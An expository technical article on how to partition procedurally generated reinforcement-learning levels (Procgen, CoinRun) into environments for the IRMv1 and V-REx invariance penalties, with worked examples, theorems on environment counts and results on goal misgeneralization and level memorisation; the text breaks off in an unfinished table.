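# How to define environments when applying invariance penalties to reinforcement learning levels

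## Levels, environments and invariance penalties

An invariance penalty is a term in a machine-learning model's training loss that encourages the model to rely on relationships that hold equally well in several sets of data, called environments. In reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and reward, much of the research on generalization uses games with thousands of computer-generated levels. These levels don't come divided into environments, so researchers have to decide how to group them. The choice matters because the penalty responds only to differences between environments. If a misleading pattern is equally strong in all of them, the penalty does not discourage the model from using it.

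### Levels and seeds

In reinforcement learning, the learner, or agent, receives an observation at each time step, chooses an action and sometimes collects a reward. Its policy gives each possible action a probability based on what the agent observes. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end, such as the character's death or its arrival at a goal. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less.

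For a long time researchers mostly tested agents on the same game they had trained them on, so an agent could score highly by memorising a route. Generating new levels is a remedy. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 small video games in which an algorithm builds new levels on demand. In one of them, CoinRun, the character starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right, past saws, enemies and chasms. The generator sets the number and type of platform sections, the positions of crates and obstacles, and the visual theme, which consists of the backgrounds, colours and sprites. The agent receives only a 64×64 colour image and picks one of 15 actions.

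A level is one generated instance of a game, fixed by a single integer called the seed. The games are deterministic, so the same seed and the same button presses give the same frames. Even in Chaser, a maze game, the enemies' seemingly random decisions follow from the seed. The number itself is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect level 7 to resemble level 8 more than level 5,000. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contrasts such seeds with benchmarks that set, say, the camera angle and the colours of objects through a list of parameters, which has some structure that an experimenter can use.

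According to PyPI's *Procgen Benchmark* page, two settings define a training set: `start_level` is the lowest seed and `num_levels` is the number of distinct levels, so values of 0 and 200 give the first 200 seeds. The usual experiment trains an agent on a finite set of levels and tests it on the full distribution, where practically every level is new to it. Cobbe and colleagues recommend 200 training levels in easy mode and 500 in hard mode. Kirk and colleagues give 200 as the standard, but the hard version is still in use, for example in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026). Each episode contains one level, and the agent meets the same levels repeatedly. An easy run lasts 25 million time steps, an average of about 125,000 per training level.

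The generalization gap is the difference between the training score and the test score. Cobbe and colleagues found strong overfitting to small training sets in almost every game, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. The gap is an imperfect measure because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, a model that performs at chance in both training and testing has a gap of zero. The goal is a better test score from the same 200 levels, and an invariance penalty is one proposed way to get it.

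### Spurious features

An agent can score poorly on test levels because it has learned to use the wrong part of the picture. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a case from *Sonic the Hedgehog*, in which the agent trained on 47 levels and was rewarded for moving to the right. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence the agent's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. All of these change with the agent's progress. In a deterministic level, the character tends to be in the same place whenever the timer shows a given time, and the clouds move backwards as the character runs forwards.

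An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still train to a reward of 5,000, the point at which the researchers stopped ordinary training. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the mean test reward rose from 1052 to 1141 for a small network and from 1130 to 1250 for a larger one. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so these gains are probably real, though they come from only 11 test levels.

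The timer is a spurious feature because it predicts good actions or rewards in training but may not do so on new levels. In a simple model by Song and colleagues, each observation has two parts. One depends on the game's state in the same way in every level, while the other's dependence on the state changes from level to level. In a linear version of the model with a single training level, a policy can rely on the changing part to any degree and still be optimal on that level. The training score therefore doesn't favor the policy that will carry over to other levels.

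The researchers could see what to cover up in Sonic, but an invariance penalty is meant for cases where nobody knows in advance which features are spurious.

### The two penalties

The idea comes from supervised learning, where a model predicts a known label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with pictures of cows and camels. Most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so a model that classifies landscapes can do well in training but fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other stand on grass. The link between grass and cows varies between the two sets, while the link between the animal's shape and its label stays the same. Training on the pooled pictures makes no use of that difference, and shuffling the data, which is common practice, destroys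 the information about which set each picture came from.

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore look for a representation of the data on top of which one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Solving this exactly means nesting one optimization inside another, so they propose a practical substitute, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[\, R^e(\Phi) \;+\; \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\; R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \,\Big]$$

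Here $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ is the set of training environments, $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, and $R^e(\Phi)$ is its risk, or average loss, on the data of environment $e$. The number $w$, fixed at 1.0, multiplies every output of the predictor, and $\nabla_{w|w=1.0}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ at that value. The weight $\lambda \geq 0$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss. Roughly, the penalty is positive if scaling all predictions up or down a little would lower the loss in environment $e$, which means the predictor is not optimal there.

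The second penalty compares the losses themselves. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, call it V-REx and minimize

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{V-REx}}(\theta) \;=\; \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)\}\big) \;+\; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $m$ is the number of environments, $R_e(\theta)$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of these $m$ losses. The weight $\beta \geq 0$ plays the part of $\lambda$. At $\beta = 0$ only ordinary training remains, and a very large $\beta$ pushes the model to make its losses equal, if need be by doing worse where it was doing best.

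For an agent, the loss in these formulas can be the error in predicting a good action, the coming rewards, or the value, which is the return the agent can expect from its present position. Krueger and colleagues used the error in predicting rewards in their reinforcement-learning experiments.

A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows that the two penalties can disagree. A variable $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the target $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The first environment has $\sigma^2 = 10$ and the second has $\sigma^2 = 20$. $X_1$ is a cause of the target, and the best slope for predicting $Y$ from it is 1 in both environments. $X_2$ is an effect of the target, and its best slope is 20/21 in the first environment and 40/41 in the second. Under squared error, the predictors $\hat{Y} = X_1$ and $\hat{Y} = X_2$ give the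 following results, with penalties shown before multiplication by $\lambda$ or $\beta$.

| Predictor | Loss at $\sigma^2=10$ | Loss at $\sigma^2=20$ | IRMv1 penalty | V-REx penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat{Y} = X_1$ | 10 | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| $\hat{Y} = X_2$ | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

IRMv1 favours the invariant predictor, $X_1$, over $X_2$ once $\lambda$ exceeds 3.5. V-REx favours $X_2$ for every value of $\beta$, because the target is noisier in the second environment and so even the right predictor has unequal losses across environments. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The problem is an ordinary one in games, where some levels are harder than others. Cobbe and colleagues note that difficulty varies a great deal between the levels of a single Procgen game.

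In practice, V-REx has still sometimes done better. Krueger and colleagues took two simulated control tasks and added to the agent's observations a copy of part of the true state, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 at test time. V-REx beat both IRMv1 and ordinary training. However, the researchers had planted these spurious features themselves and defined the environments to expose them. On four image-classification datasets from DomainBed, a suite for comparing such methods, the three approaches scored within 1.5 percentage points of each other. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) describes IRMv1 as the most widely used approximation of the original principle and reports that it does not reliably achieve invariance. So a good choice of environments does not guarantee that the penalty will help.

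### What "environment" means

The word "environment" has different meanings in work on invariance and in reinforcement learning. Arjovsky and colleagues use it for a set of data collected under one set of conditions. In reinforcement learning, it means the thing the agent acts in, which may be a whole game or one configuration of it. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020), which extends the invariance principle to policies, avoids the confusion by using "domain" for what Arjovsky and colleagues call an "environment".

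In their example, a robot in a grid-world has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They call each arrangement of key, door, goal and obstacles an environment. The colour of the key defines the domain, and each domain contains many arrangements. They trained on 48 arrangements, half with red keys and half with green, and tested on grey ones. The training set has 48 levels in Procgen's terms, but only two environments as Arjovsky and colleagues use the word.

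| Source | A whole game | One generated configuration | A set of data that the penalty compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | environment | level | – |
| Kirk and colleagues | environment | environment instance, level | – |
| Sonar and colleagues | – | environment | domain |
| Arjovsky and colleagues | – | – | environment |
| Krueger and colleagues | – | – | domain, environment |

From here on, "environment" has only the sense in the last column. "Game" refers to the game itself, and "level" refers to what one seed produces. An environment may contain one level or thousands.

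### Partitions

Both formulas require the environments to be defined in advance. The partition is the rule that assigns levels, episodes or single frames to environments, which are indexed by $e$. In the cow example, the partition was easy to find because each picture came from a known country. A Procgen level comes with only a seed, unless the experimenter extracts more information from the generator. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) also discusses learning without a given partition, where an algorithm has to infer the environments.

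For generated game levels there are four main choices:

- Each level is its own environment, so that 200 training levels make 200 environments.
- Each environment is a group of levels, for instance four groups of 50.
- Each environment holds the levels that share a visual theme, or some other quantity that the generator sets, such as the size of a maze.
- An algorithm infers the environments by clustering the data, for instance according to the errors of a model trained without a penalty.

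## What a partition allows a penalty to detect

An invariance penalty responds only to differences between environments, so it can detect a spurious feature only if the feature's relation to the target, such as the right action, differs between them. A random division of the levels does not meet this condition, however many levels there are, and some spurious features cannot be detected under any partition.

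### The detection condition

Write $C$ for a cue in the picture and $Y$ for the right action. Suppose that the two have the same joint distribution in every environment:

$$P_e(C, Y) = P_{e'}(C, Y) \quad \text{for all } e, e' \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

Then a predictor that uses only $C$ has the same loss in every environment, so the V-REx variance is zero. The best scalar multiplier is also the same in every environment, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero once training has found it. Raising $\beta$ or $\lambda$ doesn't help, because each multiplies a penalty that is zero.

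A penalty can't detect anything unless the environments differ, but a difference may not be enough. In the earlier example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, the best slope for $X_2$ varied between environments but its loss didn't, so IRMv1 detected the difference and V-REx didn't.

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) defines a set of features $S$ as invariant if, once those features are known, the environment carries no further information about the target, or $Y \perp E \mid X_S$. For invariance to exclude the target's effects, the environments must satisfy a condition called descendant activation, which requires that for every set containing an effect of the target, $P(Y \mid X_S)$ differs between at least two environments. A separate condition excludes sets that leave out a direct cause. If both conditions hold, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes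 and none of the effects, so they can also include irrelevant features. Patel's simulations, with eight features and 1,000 samples, reproduced this result every time.

The size of the difference between environments also matters. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure it in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* with a separation parameter, $\gamma$. Roughly, $\gamma$ is the largest change in any spurious feature's average value between environments when the invariant features are held fixed. At $\gamma = 0$, the invariant features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. In one of their linear models, the number of samples needed per environment is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data required.

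*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) reports a simulation with two identical environments. When there was only one invariant variable, the method recovered it poorly however much data it had. With two or three, recovery became feasible as the data grew, so a method's other assumptions can sometimes compensate for the lack of difference between environments. The V-REx and IRMv1 penalties include no such assumptions.

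### Two hundred levels, divided three ways

In a hypothetical game, the agent comes to a fork and has to go up or down. The training set has 100 levels in visual theme A and 100 in theme B. A causal cue, X, points to the path with fewer visible enemies, which is the right path in 75% of the levels in each theme (other dangers lie off screen). A cosmetic cue, Z, is a flower beside one of the paths. The flower marks the right path in 95% of A levels and 75% of B levels. Each level is the same every time the agent plays it, so a cue that is right once in a level is always right there.

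Let the loss be 0 for a right choice and 1 for a wrong one. Z is right in 95 + 75 = 170 levels and X in 150, so their average losses are 0.15 and 0.25. Ordinary training minimizes average loss, so it produces a predictor that follows Z, the flower. The table gives the V-REx variance under three partitions for a predictor that always follows one cue.

| Partition | Losses following Z | Variance for Z | Losses following X | Variance for X |
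|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each level alone (200 environments) | 0 in 170 levels, 1 in 30 | 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 | 0 in 150 levels, 1 in 50 | 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 |
| Two random halves | near 0.15 in both | 0.1275 / 199 ≈ 0.00064 in expectation | near 0.25 in both | 0.1875 / 199 ≈ 0.00094 in expectation |
| By theme | 0.05 in A, 0.25 in B | (0.10² + 0.10²) / 2 = 0.01 | 0.25 in both | 0 |

Only the partition by theme puts the larger penalty on the flower. When each level is its own environment, each loss is 0 or 1, and the variance of the losses is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of levels in which the cue is wrong. This variance doesn't depend on how the errors are spread across themes. It rises with $p$ when $p$ is below one half, so the causal cue, which has more errors here, gets the larger penalty.

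Random halves have the same problem on a smaller scale. If 100 of the 200 levels go into one half at random, the expected squared distance between that half's average loss and the overall average is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{100} \cdot \frac{200-100}{200-1} = \frac{p(1-p)}{199}$$

The other half differs from the average by the same amount in the opposite direction, so this is also the expected V-REx variance. Both penalties have shrunk by a factor of 199, and their order hasn't changed. The remaining penalty comes from which levels happened to fall into which half, not counting any noise from having only a few episodes per level.

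With single levels as environments, the V-REx objective is $30 + 0.1275\beta$ for Z and $50 + 0.1875\beta$ for X, so Z's is lower at every $\beta$. With themes as environments, it is $0.30 + 0.01\beta$ for Z and $0.50$ for X, so X's is lower once $\beta$ exceeds 20.

IRMv1 leads to the same choice. Suppose the correct path and each cue are coded as +1 or −1, the loss is squared error, and the predictor is $a$ times the cue. The penalty in an environment is then $4a^2(a - c)^2$, where $c$ is the average product of the cue and the correct path. For X, $c$ is 0.5 in both themes, so setting $a = 0.5$ removes the penalty. For Z, $c$ is 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B, so only $a = 0$ removes the penalty in both. If each level is its own environment, $c$ is always +1 or −1. The average loss is then $1 - 2a\bar{c} + a^2$ and the average penalty is $4a^2(1 - 2a\bar{c} + a^2)$, where $\bar{c}$ is 0.7 for Z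 and 0.5 for X. The loss and penalty are both lower for Z at every positive $a$, so no choice of $\lambda$ makes IRMv1 prefer the causal cue.

A partition doesn't have to match the themes perfectly, but errors greatly weaken the signal. Suppose one environment has 80 A levels and 20 B levels, the other has the reverse, and both cues keep their usual rates within each theme. The flower is wrong in 9 levels of the first environment and 21 of the second, so the losses are 0.09 and 0.21. Misplacing a fifth of the levels therefore cuts the variance by nearly two thirds, from 0.01 to 0.0036, and $\beta$ now has to exceed about 56 for X to have the lower penalized loss.

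Even with the right partition, the penalty doesn't make the model use X. If up is the right path in half the levels of each theme, an agent that always goes up has a loss of 0.5 in both themes and a penalty of zero. Only its higher ordinary loss makes it score worse than an agent that uses X. This is a simple case of Patel's result that invariance alone does not identify the causes. Too large a $\beta$ can therefore do harm in practice, since a useless predictor satisfies the penalty as well as a good one.

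### A cue that is right in every training level

A third cue, W, is right in all 200 levels. Its loss is zero in every level, so both penalties are zero under any partition. W also has the lowest ordinary loss, so if W is spurious, the training data contain no evidence of it.

CoinRun contains such a cue because the coin is always at the far right, so going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earn the same reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

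The agent's value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. In a separate test, the end wall was permeable, and the agent went straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far.

How often an agent gets the moved coin is a poor measure of what it has learned, because the coin often lies on its path anyway. In a similar experiment reported in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

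Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels greatly improved the results, and doing it in more levels helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. In the maze experiments of Langosco and colleagues, however, where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, agents kept using location as a guide until the region in which the cheese could appear was quite large.

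All these remedies change the levels. Regrouping the original 100,000 levels could not have had the same effect, because the coin is at the right-hand end in every one. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse training environments might help, but those environments would have to differ in the coin's position.

The partition matters again once a few levels separate the coin from the right-hand end. If the coin is moved in four of the 200 levels, two in each theme, a policy that goes to the right-hand end has a loss of 0.02 in both themes, and the V-REx variance by theme is still zero. If those four levels form their own environment, the policy's loss is 1 there and 0 on the other 196, and the variance is 0.25. But much of the benefit would come without any penalty, because the V-REx formula gives every environment equal weight. The four levels would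 count as much as the other 196 even at $\beta = 0$.

In principle, ordinary training can distinguish the coin from W in this case, since following the coin produces no errors and following W produces four. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why that difference may be too small. It calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, is also optimal for the true goal. Such a level gives no training signal against pursuing the proxy optimally. Suppose returns are scaled between 0 and 1, and training stops at a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the share of distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon$, that policy may pursue the proxy everywhere.

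Their experiments in three grid-world games measured what share of the training levels must be distinguishing. In a game with cheese in the corner of a maze, and another with keys and chests, ordinary training on random levels kept failing until the share reached about 10%. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough, so the 2% from CoinRun does not hold for every game.

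Abdel Sadek and colleagues did better by concentrating training on levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. With 1% distinguishing levels in the corner game, every version of this method avoided the failure. A version that also edits levels during training succeeded even when the original set had no distinguishing levels, as long as the edits could create some. This approach answers W more directly than any invariance penalty, at least where the experimenter can change the generator.

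When the training levels don't determine which cue an agent should follow, the cue it learns depends on the network and its training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, in more than 100 different training sequences. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, many of them new. Shape influenced the choice more than colour did, preferences from an early stage of training persisted into later ones, and reversing the order of two stages could significantly change the result. In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. It would therefore be unwise to rely on a guess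 about which cue an agent will pick up.

### How many environments theory asks for

Several theorems give the number of environments that is enough to rule out every spurious feature. In all of them, only environments that truly differ count toward that number, and most of the theorems assume a linear model.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al.) proves that a predictor with exactly equal losses across environments must have the true causal coefficients if the environments include three different interventions on every input variable (Theorem 1). An intervention sets one variable to a fixed value while the rest follow their usual rules. The theorem assumes that each variable is a linear function of other variables plus noise, and that the loss is squared error. V-REx approaches the equal-loss condition as $\beta$ grows.

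A simple case shows why the number is three. Suppose the predictor's coefficient on one variable is wrong by $\alpha$, and everything else is right. When an intervention sets that variable to $x$, the loss is $\alpha^2x^2 + \sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The values 2 and −2 give equal losses, so comparing these two interventions would not reveal the error. A third value, such as 3, gives a different loss unless $\alpha = 0$. In the general proof, too, equal losses lead to a quadratic equation in $x$, which has at most two solutions.

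The theorem also assumes that the model observes all direct causes of the target, that the interventions leave the target's own mechanism unchanged, and that the noise is equally large for every input. The required number of environments grows with the number of variables. At three interventions per variable, 20 meaningful variables would need 60 environments.

For IRM, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found an exact threshold. In their model the label is +1 or −1. It comes with some invariant features and $d_e$ environmental features, whose link to the label varies. All are Gaussian, and the observation is a linear mixture of them. With unlimited samples and $E$ environments in general position, the best predictor under the original IRM objective is the invariant one if and only if

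$$E > d_e$$

With fewer environments, some combination of environmental features looks invariant and also lowers the loss. Suppose there are two environments and two environmental features, each with noise of variance 1. The first feature's average equals the label in environment 1 and is zero in environment 2, and the second feature does the opposite. Each feature alone varies between the environments, but their sum has an average equal to the label and noise of variance 2 in both, so the penalty doesn't rule it out. Adding a third environment in which neither feature predicts anything would show that the sum isn't invariant. By this count, a partition into two themes can handle only one spurious dimension.

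*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) shows a similar effect in three small simulations with two features. Two environments always left two candidate sets of invariant features, and adding a third environment left one.

Other methods and assumptions can lower the number of environments needed. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) describes an algorithm that needs $\lceil d_s/k \rceil + 1$ environments for $d_s$ spurious dimensions when it can use information from $k$ classes. With 15 classes, the number of actions in Procgen, 100 spurious dimensions would take 8 environments instead of 101. The algorithm in *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) needs only on the order of $\log d_s$ environments, under a different assumption about how the spurious features vary together. These lower numbers don't carry over to V-REx or IRMv1, which are different algorithms.

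Meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee that IRMv1 works, either. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) analyses a linear problem with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two environments. That is enough environments by Rosenfeld and colleagues' count, although the noise isn't Gaussian. IRMv1's constraints still allow four solutions. One is the right predictor, one always outputs zero, and two use the spurious feature. One of the last two has a lower training loss than the right predictor, and most training runs didn't end at the right predictor. Huh and Baidya propose another penalty that compares the average product of output and label across environments. In linear problems, it removes all spurious features when there are more environments than spurious features and the environments are in general position.

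The number of environments can also mislead, because a few diverse environments can be more useful than many similar ones, as Zhou and colleagues argue. Two environments can be enough if there is only one spurious dimension. With more dimensions, the differences between environments have to cover every spurious direction. A large $\gamma$ doesn't ensure this, since it may come from one feature while others hardly change. Zhou and colleagues also construct problems where an exhaustive search would find the invariant feature from a manageable amount of data but, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume, no fast algorithm can.

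Adding environments can also eliminate useful features. According to *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), each new environment tightens the constraint, so the set of features that are invariant across all environments can only shrink. A feature that predicts well in only some environments is lost. In a game, for example, the position of a key may matter only in levels with locked doors.

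### Why game levels seldom fit the theorems

The theorems require environments that come from different distributions. Large random groups of seeds share a distribution, because one generator makes all the levels in the same way. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, such groups would have the same environmental averages, apart from chance differences, and any number of them would count as one environment. An experimenter therefore can't reach the threshold by splitting 200 levels into more random groups.

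A new seed can change the layout, the enemies, the crates and the theme all at once, so changing the seed is not an intervention on a single variable. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) applies the causal approach to reinforcement learning and treats the environments as different interventions. One of its two methods selects the variables that cause the reward, but it assumes that the variables are given and that their relations to the reward and the next state are linear. A Procgen agent gets only pixels, so it would also have to discover the variables.

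The assumption of equal noise fails too, since some levels are harder than others. As the agent's policy improves, it also reaches new parts of a level, so the distribution in each environment changes during training even though the levels stay the same. Krueger and colleagues observe that in reinforcement learning both the mix of inputs and the amount of noise vary naturally, through randomness in the environment and the policy. The change in inputs should favour V-REx, and the change in noise should favour IRM.

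Nonlinearity is probably the most serious obstacle, because a picture is not a linear mixture of the features that matter. For the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that has a tiny IRM penalty and agrees with the invariant predictor on almost all the training data. On environments far enough from the training ones, the constructed predictor behaves almost exactly like a model from ordinary training, and it can be wrong nearly every time if the spurious correlations are reversed there. Similar results hold for V-REx and related penalties.

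Training environments that cover the whole range of possible ones would prevent this, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training could then be expected to do just as well. Procgen's usual test levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so such a drastic failure is less likely there, but so is a large advantage over ordinary training. Their argument assumes unlimited data, however, and a penalty may still help with 200 training levels.

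## Each level as its own environment

The simplest partition treats each training level as its own environment. The seed already identifies each frame's level, so no extra labeling is needed. In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the 200 environments from 200 levels would be enough to rule out 199 spurious dimensions if they were in general position. Keeping levels separate also preserves differences that random groups average away, since two levels can differ in almost everything.

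But Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting data by an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance that the penalty is supposed to find. The seed is such a variable. In the 200-level example, each cue was either right or wrong in any one level, so the penalty treated even the causal cue as unstable.

### A level as a fixed function

Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal account of a level, which they call an instance. Level $i$ is a deterministic function from a sequence of actions to everything that follows from it:

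$$\tau^i_t:\ (a_0, \dots, a_{t-1})\ \mapsto\ (s_0, \dots, s_t;\ o_0, \dots, o_t;\ r_1, \dots, r_t)$$

Here $a$ stands for actions, $s$ for game states, $o$ for observations and $r$ for rewards. In this account, the generator first draws a starting state and a visual style, such as a background theme, that lasts for the whole level. For each action the agent could take next, the generator then draws one outcome from the game's general rules and permanently fixes it. These outcomes form a tree with a branch for each action at each step. With Procgen's 15 actions and 50 steps, the tree can have up to $15^{50}$ paths, or about $6 \times 10^{58}$.

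All the paths an agent can take through a level belong to one draw from the generator. Bertran and colleagues therefore compare a level to a single sample in supervised learning. An agent can find new branches by playing the same level thousands of times, but it is still learning from one sample.

Under the general rules, the next state depends only on the present state and action, but when an agent trains on a finite set of levels, earlier events can also help it predict the next state because they can identify the level. For example, if only one training level has two enemies before the first platform, an agent that has met both can predict what comes next. Bertran and colleagues show that averaging over randomly drawn sets of levels recovers the general rules, so this extra information matters less as the set grows.

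### When recognising the level pays

Lemma 3 of Bertran and colleagues describes the conflict between the training levels and the full game. Let $V^I_\pi$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on the set of training levels $I$, and $V_\pi$ its expected return on the full distribution. An agent can base its actions on one of two summaries of what it has seen so far. The summary $b$ gives only the probable state of the game, while $b^I$ gives the probable training level and the agent's place in that level's tree. If $\pi^I$ is the best policy for the training levels, then

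$$\max_{\pi(b^I)} V^I_\pi \;\ge\; \max_{\pi(b)} V^I_\pi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\pi(b)} V_\pi \;\ge\; V_{\pi^I}$$

The first inequality means that a policy that recognises the level can score higher in training than any general policy could. The second means that the resulting policy can do worse than a general one on the full game. Neither inequality has to be strict, so a game might have no such conflict.

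They show how large the conflict can be with a bandit, a game with one state in which the player repeatedly chooses among $K$ actions. Action 0 pays 1 with probability $\bar p$, and each of the others pays 1 with a lower probability $\underline p$. The best general policy is always to choose action 0. In a single fixed level, however, the generator has already settled the outcome of each action at each point in the tree. The chance that at least one action pays at a given point is

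$$1 - (1-\bar p)(1-\underline p)^{K-1}$$

With 15 actions, $\bar p = 0.6$ and $\underline p = 0.3$, the general policy earns 0.6 per play. An agent that has memorised which actions give a reward on the level, and picks among them at random, earns 0.997. On a new level the same choices earn only about 0.34 per play, because most of the memorised actions were inferior ones that happened to give a reward. As the number of actions grows, the memorised policy's return on new levels can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible, while its training return approaches the maximum.

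The same pattern appears in CoinRun. Bertran and colleagues trained an agent on 500 levels for 256 million frames. It scored 9.74 out of 10 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on unlimited levels scored 9.14 on the same 500 levels and 9.05 on new ones. On the training levels it solved, the second agent took 4.65 frames longer on average than the first, though the difference varied widely. This fits their explanation that the first agent had learned to speedrun, for example by jumping without looking because it had learned that the landing spot was safe. They propose to remedy this with an ensemble of policies trained on different subsets of levels.

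If one image is enough to identify the level, an agent can do this without memory of earlier frames. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, then used a linear classifier to predict the level from the agent's internal representation of a single frame. The classifier was correct 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Across games and ways of choosing training levels, the amount of level information in the representation correlated at 0.6 with the generalization gap.

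A per-level penalty does little to discourage such an agent. Like the cue W, an agent that makes no errors on the training levels incurs neither penalty under any partition. Treating each level as its own environment makes the problem worse, because V-REx penalises a general predictor when levels differ in difficulty, and an agent can equalise its losses by recognising the levels.

The risk is greatest when the loss is the error in predicting value. Two levels can look alike at some moment and still lead to different returns. Garcin and colleagues point out that perfect value prediction on the training levels therefore requires the agent to know which level it is in. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) later compared agents that use one representation for both policy and value with agents that learn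 two. Consistent with this argument, learning separate representations reduced the level information in the policy representation by 20% and raised it in the value representation by 35%.

Trying to remove all level information would be a mistake. In an example from the 2025 paper, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. If one level has many defective parts and another has few, even a representation that records only the right decision reveals something about the level. In the 2024 experiments, the sampling method that reduced level information most also had the worst final test scores.

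### A bound that counts levels

Lemma 4 of Bertran and colleagues limits the expected difference between training and test returns:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\,\big|V^I_\pi - V_\pi\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{|I|}\; \mathrm{MI}(I, \pi)}$$

The constant $C$ is chosen so that no value exceeds $C/2$ in magnitude, and $|I|$ is the number of training levels. $\mathrm{MI}(I, \pi)$ is the mutual information between the training set and the learned policy, or roughly how much the policy reveals about which levels it was trained on. If this information stays the same, quadrupling the number of levels halves the bound. The number of frames or episodes per level does not appear in the bound.

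CoinRun returns lie between 0 and 10, so $C = 20$, and with 200 levels the bound is $2\sqrt{\mathrm{MI}}$. If a policy contains just one nat of information per level (about 1.4 bits), the bound is 28, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 10. The lemma is informative only for policies that contain little information about their training levels.

The 2024 and 2025 papers restate the bound using the information that the policy or its representation carries about the current level. With 200 levels, this information is at most $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$ nats, which would limit the CoinRun gap to 4.6 points. This limit can't hold for every policy, since one that played the 200 levels from memory and stood still in all others would have a gap of 10. The information is better used as a diagnostic, and the correlation of 0.6 is reasonable support for that use. Measuring it also requires no test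 levels.

### How many frames each level gets

Even for an agent that hasn't memorised anything, the penalties require an estimate of the loss, or its derivative, in each level. Procgen agents usually learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which alternates between collecting frames with the current policy and updating the policy on them. In the easy setting, Cobbe and colleagues run 64 copies of the game in parallel for 256 steps each, giving $64 \times 256 = 16{,}384$ frames per round. PPO goes through these frames three times, in eight minibatches each time. The hard setting uses four times as many copies.

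| | Easy, 200 levels | Hard, 500 levels |
|---|---|---|
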